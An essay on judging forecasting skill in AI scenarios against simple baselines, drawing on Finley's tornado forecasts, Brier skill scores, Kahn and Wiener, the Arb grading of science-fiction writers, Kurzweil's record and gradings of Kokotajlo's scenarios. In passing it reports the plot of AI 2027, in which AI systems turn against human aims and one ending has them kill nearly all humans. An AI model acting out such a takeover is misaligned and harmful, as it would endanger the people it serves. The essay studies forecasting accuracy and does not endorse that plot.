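# Do AI scenario writers beat simple baselines? Separating forecasting skill from luck

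## Why a high share of correct predictions does not show skill

An AI scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years. The writer dates events, describes what AI systems can do at each date, and usually describes how companies and governments react. Most of the argument about whether anyone can do this well concerns two scenarios. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at the AI company OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025, he and several colleagues published AI 2027, a more detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly all humans in 2030.

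Once the dates have passed, a grader can check such a story against events. The grader usually pulls out every statement that events could confirm or refute and rewrites each one as a claim with a date. AI 2027 contains many such claims. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, went over the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI risk. In the story, in early 2026 AI makes software progress in AI research 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would manage, and in early 2027 China steals the model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI system) of the leading American company. The grader marks each claim right or wrong. The share that came true is the hit rate, and graders have worked out something like it for both scenarios.

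A reader can't judge a hit rate of, say, 80% without knowing what someone with no special insight would have scored on the same list. If a person who simply assumed that things would go on as before would also have scored 80%, the writer has shown no skill. Meteorologists had this argument in the 1880s over a hit rate well above 80%.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service. In the spring of 1884 he issued tornado forecasts, mostly for eight-hour periods, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. For each district and period he wrote that conditions either favoured tornadoes or did not, and afterwards he checked whether anyone had reported a funnel cloud there. In July he published his results, with more than 95% of the forecasts correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools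 the figures for March, April and May:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that, because tornadoes are rare, anyone who had forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally hard, and nearly all of his correct forecasts were of the easier kind.

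Finley did have real information about where tornadoes would strike. When he forecast a tornado, one followed 28% of the time; when he forecast none, one followed less than 1% of the time. Gilbert calculated that if Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have come true by luck (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803), whereas 28 did. Finley's 96.6% hit rate does not reveal this skill. A high hit rate is poor evidence of skill, and a forecaster whose hit rate is below the baseline's may still have some.

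In the monthly figures, Finley beat the "no tornado" rule in one of four subsets, the eight-hour periods in May. He got 8 of 558 forecasts wrong there, while the rule would have got 14 wrong. The May result alone is weak evidence of skill, because he lost to the rule in the other three subsets and the May subset contains only 14 tornadoes.

AI moves so fast that the easy prediction, the equivalent of "no tornado", is usually that current trends will continue, with larger models, higher test scores and more money. A scenario writer who makes many such predictions will get a high hit rate, much as Finley did by forecasting "no tornado" on quiet afternoons.

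### The Brier score and the skill score

The comparison needs a measure of error. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who discussed it in 1950. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all the questions is the Brier score:

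Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1.

The skill score then sets the forecaster's error against that of a baseline, meaning a simple forecast that needs no special insight:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

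A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. In an invented example, a scenario writer gives probabilities for four claims, and a survey from the same month records experts' views on the same claims.

| Claim | Came true? | Writer | Experts | Writer's squared error | Experts' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
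| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | Yes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| D | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.075 | 0.10 |

If a grader counts any probability above one half as a "yes", the writer and the experts both have a hit rate of 100%. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.075 for the writer and 0.10 for the experts (lower is better). The writer's skill score against the experts is 1 − 0.075 ÷ 0.10 = 0.25, even though the experts did better on claim D. Against someone who answers 50% every time, the writer's score is 1 − 0.075 ÷ 0.25 = 0.70. Both figures are correct, so a skill score is not very informative unless the baseline is stated. Even the 0.25 would not establish skill on four claims, because that requires a margin over the baseline larger than luck would explain.

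Most scenarios contain flat statements where this example has probabilities. If the grader treats a flat statement as a probability of 1, its squared error is 0 when it comes true and 1 when it does not, so the Brier score equals the share of claims that were wrong. Finley's forecasts were also flat statements. He made 95 errors and the "no tornado" rule would have made 51, so his skill score against that rule is 1 − 95 ÷ 51 = −0.86. The same forecasts score 0.36 against a random forecaster who called 100 tornadoes, because that forecaster would have made about 147 errors. Murphy traces this second comparison to the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who published it in 1888.

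Finley's score also suffered because he could forecast only "tornado" or "no tornado". If he had instead given a 28% chance each time he forecast a tornado and 0.9% each time he didn't, his Brier score would have been about 0.0153. Always forecasting the overall frequency, 1.8%, would have scored a worse 0.0179 or so, giving Finley a skill score of roughly 0.14. This comparison is generous to him, since nobody knew those percentages in advance. Still, it suggests how much flat claims can lower the score of a forecaster who does know something, and scenario writers make such claims throughout their work.

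Meteorologists often use "hit rate" for the share of actual tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, as does CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre. By that definition, Finley's hit rate is 28 out of 51, or 55%. In scenario grading, however, the term means the share of the forecaster's claims that came true.

### Three baselines for a scenario

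The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which predicts that every quantity will stay at its last known value and nothing notable will happen. It needs only current data, and a grader can compare it with almost any claim. It is easy to beat on a rising quantity, since anyone who had noticed the rise would do better, but hard to beat on whether a specific dramatic event will happen in a specific year, because most such events do not happen. Weather forecasters have long taken it seriously because the best simple rule for tomorrow's weather is that it will resemble today's, although the rule is often wrong.

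Trend extrapolation continues a measured past rate of change by a stated rule. It suits quantities with a history, such as computing power, revenue or test scores. The same series can yield different forecasts depending on the starting year and on whether the rule continues a yearly amount or a yearly percentage. The forecast also depends on the assumptions behind the rule. In a discussion in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a *Daedalus* issue on long-range forecasting, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled that an American planning body in 1935 forecast a United States population of 165 million by 1990. The country already had about 190 million people in 1965. The forecast assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would last, and its readers forgot the assumption. The sociologist Daniel Bell said in the same discussion that he and his colleagues on another forecasting project had come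 to distrust extrapolation for anything beyond "the barest kind of baseline", but grading scenarios requires only a baseline of that kind.

The contemporary expert baseline is what surveyed experts or forecasters expected when the scenario's author was writing. It assumes only that informed opinion at the time is a reasonable standard. Experts can take account of things no trend line captures, and they can be asked about wars, laws and thefts as easily as about numbers. But the survey must have been done at the time, since people asked later would already know how things turned out. Muehlhauser (2016) faced this problem in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, which examined a famous list of 100 technology forecasts from 1967. Without a poll of experts from that time, he could not tell how surprising or obvious each forecast would have looked to them.

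The two AI 2027 claims mentioned earlier show that not every baseline works for every claim. For the 1.5-fold speed-up of AI software progress, the no-change forecast is whatever speed-up AI already provided in April 2025. Trend extrapolation requires measurements of the speed-up from several earlier dates. For the theft of model weights, there is no data series to extrapolate. The no-change forecast is that no such theft occurs, and a useful expert baseline would need a survey question about this kind of theft with a similar deadline. A grader who uses one baseline for a whole scenario will therefore either leave out many claims or compare some of them with a very weak forecast.

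### The surprise-free projection

Scenario writers had their own baseline from early on. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist whom some historians call the father of scenario analysis, ran long-range studies at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he co-founded. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published the book *The Year 2000* and an essay drawing on the same work, *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967). The essay starts from thirteen long-running trends, including population growth, urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capacity for mass destruction. It carries these forward to 2000 and adds whatever else informed people expected at the time. Kahn and Wiener call the result a "surprise-free" projection, one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Around it they build eight "canonical variations", in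 which the world becomes more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered than in that projection.

They liken the surprise-free projection to the economist's "naive" projection, which assumes that current tendencies continue, and they suggest that a sceptical reader may find it useful mainly as a norm for comparison. But they put more into it than an economist would. They gave the naive projection of world population in 2000 as about 7.2 billion and their own surprise-free figure as 6.4 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the naive figure missed by 1.1 billion and theirs by 0.3 billion. Measured by absolute error, their skill score relative to the naive projection is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.73. One figure from an essay full of them cannot establish skill, but it does show that the surprise-free and naive projections are different baselines. The surprise-free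 projection contains a good deal of expert judgement and sits somewhere between trend extrapolation and the contemporary expert baseline.

Kahn and Wiener did not expect their projection to come true. They considered what a similar exercise in 1900 or 1933 would have missed (two world wars, the fall of five dynasties, the Depression, decolonisation) and judged that probably nobody would have predicted most of it. Their own projection leaves out invasion, revolution, famine and economic collapse, and they remark that thirty-three years without many surprises would itself be very surprising. Surprises did occur, and their chart of the world economy in 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which lasted that long. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, they explain that such a projection can be more probable than any of 999 rivals and still have much less than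 a one in a hundred chance of happening.

A story can be almost certainly false as a whole and still get 90% of its claims right. If it makes fifty independent claims, each 90% likely, on average 45 will come true. The most probable complete story is the one in which all fifty come true, but its probability is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A baseline that nobody believes as a whole can therefore still be a good standard for comparing claims one at a time.

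Lifland describes the same problem for scenario writers. If each month carries a 3% chance of some wild event, the best guess for any single month is that none happens, but a writer who makes that guess every month ends up with a story that is too quiet. Over two years, the chance of at least one wild event is about 52% if the months are independent. A forecaster who always predicts no change would be right in 97% of months, on average, but more likely than not wrong about the two years as a whole. The ranking of forecasters can therefore depend on the unit a grader counts, as it did when each of Finley's quiet days counted as much as a tornado.

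### The objection that scenarios are not forecasts

Many scenario writers would object that they were not forecasting. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Kahn warned elsewhere against using a scenario as a predictive device, and listed aims such as stretching the imagination and clarifying issues. Lifland makes a milder version of this argument about AI 2027. He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something definite to disagree with, so he and his coauthors made theirs as plausible as they could at the level of detail they wanted. They knew that many details were unlikely. For example, they had to give their AI systems particular goals, and he recalls that they put the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

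This seems right about the details, and it affects grading. If the authors gave a claim a 15% chance and it fails, their squared error is 0.02, but a grader who reads the claim as a definite prediction records an error of 1. If the claim comes true, that grader records no error, even though the authors thought it unlikely and their squared error should be 0.72.

The objection that scenarios are not forecasts is much weaker when someone uses a scenario as a track record. Anyone who cites Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as a reason to trust AI 2027 is treating the essay's claims as forecasts and counting the ones that came true. They then also have to count the ones that did not, and ask what a baseline would have scored on the same list. A defender can say that a failed detail was only an illustration, but then a similar detail earns no credit when it comes true, and the defender has to decide which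 details are illustrations before looking at the outcomes.

The texts usually make it possible to tell forecasts from illustrations. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener's disclaimer as covering their big pictures of the world in 2000, but not their many concrete statements about technology, some of which they explicitly call probable. He thinks it would be unfair to call them poor forecasters because none of their big pictures came true, but that the concrete statements can be graded. AI 2027 has a similar split. Lifland says that on the largest points, such as whether the AI systems turn against human aims and how far governments get involved, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. The year in the title was close to the one each author considered most likely. They also published separate numerical forecasts of computing power and the pace of AI progress, which are clearly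 not illustrations.

Scenarios that branch need another grading rule, because giving credit whenever any branch comes true gives the author several guesses at one question. AI 2027 has two endings, and its authors thought the catastrophic one more likely. Kahn and Wiener offered eight variations on their standard world. A fair grader would either grade only the branch that the author called most likely, or ask for a probability on each branch and score those probabilities, and would apply the same rule to the baseline.

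## What older technology forecasts show when no baseline was recorded

Hundreds of long-range technology forecasts from the twentieth century have passed their target dates, and several people have graded them. The reported hit rates range from 3% to 86%. The forecasters differed in ability, but the graders also differed in strictness, and the published hit rates for Ray Kurzweil alone span that whole range. None of these graders had a poll of experts from the time to compare with the forecasts.

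### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000*, the book in which Kahn and Wiener set out their surprise-free projection, also lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from a range of sciences, some from industry and some from universities, to rate each one independently. Muehlhauser gives the scale:

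| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bingo) | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 (Okay) | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 (Not yet) | It has not happened but might |
| 4 (Oops) | Wrong |
| 5 (What?) | Wrong, and absurd to have predicted |

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and power generation, and ground-based missile defence.

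The pass mark combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If seven judges say "okay" and one says "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four say "bingo" and four say "not yet", the average is 2 and it passes. The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

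Kahn and Wiener wrote of their list of 100 innovations that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser prefers to read this as meaning that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, though he also considers a softer reading, that most items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. He prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even money give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If those were less likely than the first hundred, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

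On either reading they were overconfident, and a grader can show this without a poll from 1967. If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Judging whether Kahn and Wiener chose their hundred innovations well is much harder. The 45 that arrived by 2000 would reflect unusual foresight if informed people in 1967 would have expected 20, but poor judgement if they would have expected 60. Muehlhauser therefore declines to call 45% good or bad. The book offers a partial substitute for the missing baseline, a third list of ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not believe would happen by 2000. A grader could check whether the hundred came true more often than the 25, and the 25 more often than the ten. That would at least test whether Kahn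 and Wiener could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, though most informed people of the time might have ranked the lists the same way.

### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* explains that he chose the three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and that they are famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Arb therefore excluded their fiction. It collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by pattern-matching and by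 hand. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each data cell they got corrected.

Each prediction received a correctness mark of 2 (unambiguously right), 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) or 0 (unambiguously wrong). It also received a difficulty rating, the grader's judgement of how far it departed from what people believed when the author made it:

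| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Arb multiplies correctness by difficulty to get a score it calls "smartness", which its data file divides by 10 so that the maximum is 1. Clarke's 1986 prediction that doctors would consult computers for second opinions got 2 for correctness and 3 for difficulty, so its smartness is 0.6. A wrong prediction gets 0 whatever its difficulty. The file then multiplies smartness by the logarithm of the number of years ahead the prediction looked and by a weight for subject, which is 1 for pure technology, 0.66 for its economic effects and 0.33 for its cultural effects.

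Karnofsky reported results for predictions at least 30 years ahead and left the near misses out of the percentage:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out near misses | Right, counting near misses as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, difficulty 4–5 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
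| Clarke, difficulty 4–5 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, difficulty 4–5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

How near misses are scored matters most for Asimov's predictions about pure technology. He had 11 right, 4 wrong and 8 near misses, which is 73% right by Karnofsky's method and 48% if near misses count as wrong.

The difficulty ratings are the study's closest thing to a baseline, because they stand in for what informed people expected at the time. They don't seem to do this very well. Claims that experts already agreed on should come true far more often than claims that went beyond every trend. But excluding near misses, 45% of the three writers' pooled predictions rated 1 to 3 came true, compared with 40% of those rated 4 or 5. For Asimov and Clarke, the harder predictions came true slightly more often than the easier ones, though each had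 fewer than 25 hard predictions that were clearly right or wrong.

One explanation is hindsight. The graders in 2022 knew what had happened, which makes it hard to judge how surprising a claim would have seemed in 1964. Some individual ratings are odd. In Clarke's book about life in 2019, a man starts "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, and Arb's file gives this a difficulty of 1, the level for things already generally known. Clarke also predicted in 1964 that by about 2000 people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered the difficulty of this prediction to 3, but Karnofsky disagreed and found it more impressive than any of Clarke's remaining predictions rated 4.

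The other explanation is that conventional opinion was wrong, especially about space travel, so agreeing with it didn't help. A poll from the time would then have been an easy baseline to beat, and 45% might be a good score. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post that Muehlhauser wrote before his study of Kahn and Wiener, offers some support for the idea that informed opinion was easy to beat, though for the opposite reason. His impression from reading old forecasts was that "elite common sense" had almost always badly underestimated what would become technically possible. He also thought futurists had done far better on that question, but were often too early and no better than anyone else at foreseeing social effects or which inventions would sell. He wanted a systematic survey to check these impressions. The two explanations lead to opposite verdicts on Asimov and Clarke, and a poll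 of engineers from 1964 would show which is right.

### Whether the record is fine or poor

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and he called the overall record "fine". He acknowledged that he had no clear numerical benchmark, so he read the predictions, judged how hard they seemed, and linked to the full lists so that others could disagree. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for Arb, was slightly less favorable and called the three not great but not terrible.

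Much of Karnofsky's case rests on single predictions. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, that a manned expedition would be in planning, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books. These predictions were specific and correct. Heinlein's hits included a prediction that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so exactly one of the two had to be correct.

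The best-known objection came later in 2022 from Dan Luu, a software engineer who had graded a different set of futurists and found their record very poor. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a later test of machine grading, cites his analysis as the opposing view. Luu's main complaint was that Karnofsky excluded near misses, which raised every percentage. Luu thought they should have counted as misses. He also found predictions marked right that he would have refused to grade because no outcome could prove them wrong, such as a statement that computers "may well" foster creativity. Even so, he accepted that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists he had graded if the count were stricter.

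That concession narrows the disagreement. Reading claims exactly as written, Luu scored Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. The novelists scored 28% to 40% by the strictest count of Arb's own marks. Luu seems right about the vague predictions, because nobody can compute a baseline's score on a claim that cannot fail. But neither his low percentages nor Karnofsky's figures show whether the forecasters had skill. If informed people in 1999 would have given each of a futurist's claims a 2% chance, getting 7% of them right would be remarkable. Luu's best argument against this defence is that the hits he found for Kurzweil were mostly dull, such as continued growth in the use of hearing implants, while the bold claims failed.

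In the older studies, Karnofsky kept finding hit rates of 40% to 50% on interesting predictions, often from people who had been far too confident. He concluded that forecasters can be overconfident and still have something worth hearing. That conclusion is sound, and Kahn and Wiener are a good example. The recurring 40% to 50% is weaker evidence, because forecasters can reach almost any hit rate by choosing harder or easier claims. Two more papers, which Karnofsky found through Muehlhauser's 2019 survey, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, had overall accuracy rates outside that range, at 76% and 37%. He had read only their abstracts, and he said the numbers were difficult to interpret without a feel for how challenging the predictions had been.

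### Ray Kurzweil, from 86% to 3%

Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of accelerating technology, published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded his 147 predictions for 2009 himself and told Fortune (2017) that 86% had been correct, naming self-driving cars as one that had not. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another professional futurist, gives Kurzweil's breakdown: 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% includes the essentially correct predictions, which an admirer who repeated the figure described as off by a year or two. The blogger had graded his own forecasts in the same way and found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

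In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, published an outside check, *Assessing Kurzweil*. He extracted 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book and asked volunteers to rate each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of the nine volunteers' judgements, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a site where volunteers earned points, graded the same predictions on the same scale. They rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong had earlier graded ten of the predictions himself and found five at least partly true.

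He repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports a considerably worse result. Thirty-four volunteers, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, made 3,078 judgements of 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false. On the most disputed predictions, the standard deviation of the ratings reached 1.7, where the maximum is 2 and occurs when half the graders say "true" and half say "false".

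Luu objected that these are shares of votes, not of predictions, and that volunteers could skip predictions, which distorts the totals. The second point matters little for 2019, because 24 volunteers graded all 105 predictions and supplied 82% of the votes. The first point is correct. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction, only 3 of the 105 (3%) rounded to "true". But averaging pulls predictions towards the middle of the scale, so the 3% should be reported with the share that rounded to "false" by the same method. That was 32 predictions, or 30%, compared with 52% of the votes.

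Luu's own figure of 7% comes from a different list, Wikipedia's collection of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when the admirer cited it in support of the 86% figure. The list covers several books and target dates. Luu could rate 59 of the claims and judged 4 correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
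| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | Votes for true or weakly true | 42% |
| The second volunteer group | The same 172 | Votes for true or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | Votes for true or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | 59 with various dates | Right exactly as written | 7% |
| Luu, from the 34 volunteers' votes | 105 about 2019 | Average vote rounds to true | 3% |

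The 86% and 7% figures therefore come from different predictions judged by different standards. The cleanest comparison is between the two volunteer groups that judged the same predictions for 2009 on the same scale, and their results still differed by 12 percentage points.

Graders also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial. Arb split one sentence of Clarke's about the jobs robots would do by 2019 into at least five claims and marked four right. A grader who required the whole sentence to be true would have recorded one miss. Context can matter as much. Heinlein wrote in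 1949 that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. The first satellite went up eight years later, but Arb marked him wrong because the surrounding passage is about ordinary people retiring to the Moon.

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told Armstrong's volunteers to ignore triviality, and gave "people will breathe oxygen" as an example of a prediction to mark true. This makes grading simpler, but it leaves little support for Armstrong's conclusion about the 2009 results, which was that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster because even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked what the chance rate was, the answer in the discussion was that this was a subjective impression, and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate for such varied claims. One reader remembered going through the book in high school, soon after it came out, and marking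 in the margins which predictions he agreed with. If he found the copy, those notes would be a real baseline from the time, though from only one teenager.

The choice of grader can change whether a forecaster beats even a crude baseline. One such baseline assumes that every one of Kurzweil's predictions will fail. If his predictions are treated as claims made with certainty, then by his own count he made 20 errors in 147 predictions and the baseline would have made 127, so his skill score is 1 − 20 ÷ 127 = 0.84. By Luu's count, he made 55 errors in 59 predictions and the baseline would have made 4, so his skill score is 1 − 55 ÷ 4 = −12.75.

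### Grading by machine

Software might make grading more consistent, and Jonny Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested this on Arb's study. He gave language models an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star* and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them on Arb's scale from 0 to 2. The first model he tried, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. A later one, o1, found between 12 and 17. In the run Spicer reports, o1 found 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. Ten predictions were on both lists, and 7 of those had the same score.

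With a sample of only ten, seven matches are consistent with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The result may also make the method look better than it is, since Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the marks closer to Arb's, which had generally been more lenient. Agreement with Arb would show only that the model grades as Arb does. Spicer did not attempt the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be trickier. Those ratings are the part of the rubric that stands in for a baseline.

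### Why a modest lead over a baseline disappears

A grader's strictness can change the gap between the scenario writer's score and the baseline's, even though the same grader marks both. It has no effect on the gap where the two made the same prediction, because they are right or wrong together. But where they disagree, each ruling gives a point to one and not the other, so reversing a ruling moves the gap by two points.

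Suppose a writer makes 100 predictions and 60 of them match the baseline's. If a lenient grader decides that 22 of the other 40 came true, the writer leads by 22 to 18. If a stricter grader counts five of those 22 as near misses and marks them wrong, the baseline leads by 23 to 17. Arb classed 15% of the predictions in its first results table as ambiguous or near misses, which would be 15 disputable rulings on a list of 100.

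Very large differences can survive this uncertainty in grading, provided that the same graders applied the same rules to both sides. Of the predictions that Arb rated hardest, Asimov got 10 out of 28 right and Heinlein 1 out of 18 if every near miss counts as a miss, or 17 and 2 if every near miss counts as a hit. Asimov stays ahead however the near misses are graded, but a different grader could erase a writer's lead of five or ten points over expert opinion.

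## How the best-known AI scenarios have been graded

AI scenarios set much nearer dates than Clarke or Kurzweil did, so graders could check the best-known ones within a few years. Most of the gradings come from one person working quickly, from the scenario's own authors, or from a language model. No grading included a baseline scored on the same claims, though AI 2027's self-grading came close for two numbers.

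### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the 2022, 2023 and 2024 chapters of Kokotajlo's scenario. He listed anything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction. For example, he turned the line "The hype is building" into a claim about 2022. He then marked each claim for correctness and difficulty with Arb's rubric, which took about an hour. He relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search when he was particularly unsure.

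| Chapter | Fully correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Total | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 partly correct claims and 6 wrong ones, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Elsewhere in the post he counts 33 claims. He gives an average correctness mark of 1.43 out of 2, while the yearly figures imply 1.34. He revised several marks after showing a first version to Eli Lifland, so the table and the average may come from different versions. These discrepancies are too small to matter much. Lifland's influence on the marks matters more, because he was by then working on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, whose work Spicer was grading. Lifland advised Spicer on the marks but did not check every claim carefully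 or endorse every mark.

Spicer was impressed that more than half of the story's claims came true in full, even though Kokotajlo had offered it as one way things might go. Spicer also thought it natural that the share of claims that came true fell from year to year. The first chapter covers a year that began less than five months after Kokotajlo published, and a no-change forecast would probably also have done better for that year than for later ones.

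Spicer singled out three hits. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2023 AI revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs "within a year or so", that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of the year before, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training computation). For the third, Spicer first cited a model trained with less than a tenth of that amount. He corrected the source after a commenter pointed him to Grok-2, a better example that used about 3 × 10²⁵.

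The two predictions that seemed furthest off to Spicer were both for 2024. One was that hype would begin to fade as chatbot growth slowed, though another commenter thought Kokotajlo had been exactly right about this. The other was that the chip shortage would ease because the industry had built "lots of new fabs", or chip factories. Spicer found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three looked capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

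Spicer compared his averages for Kokotajlo with Arb's for Asimov. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and Asimov 0.82. On "smartness", the product of the two marks (here out of 10), Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

Dividing a writer's average smartness by their average correctness gives the average difficulty of their claims, weighted by how correct each one was. This is a rough guide to which claims earned the points. The result is about 3.0 for Asimov and about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, whose score lies between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". None of the claims that Spicer rated 1 or 2 for difficulty failed outright. If the difficulty ratings are right, an expert baseline from August 2021 would have earned a good share of Kokotajlo's points. But Spicer assigned the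 ratings quickly and with hindsight, so they may be wrong, and nobody scored such a baseline.

Spicer's list of claims also depended partly on his own choices. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, extract the predictions independently, and it returned 29, of which he judged 23 valid. It found two that he had missed, including one about the growth of the chatbot market in which Kokotajlo had written "I predict". It also merged separate claims and invented a 2030 deadline for one. When o3-mini graded the claims, its marks for correctness differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale.

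The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the year ahead and later grades them. Of 69 predictions, it lists 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% correct if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo gets 54% and 67% by the same two methods, and he was mostly predicting further ahead. But the forecasts and graders were different, so the report's scores are not a baseline for his.

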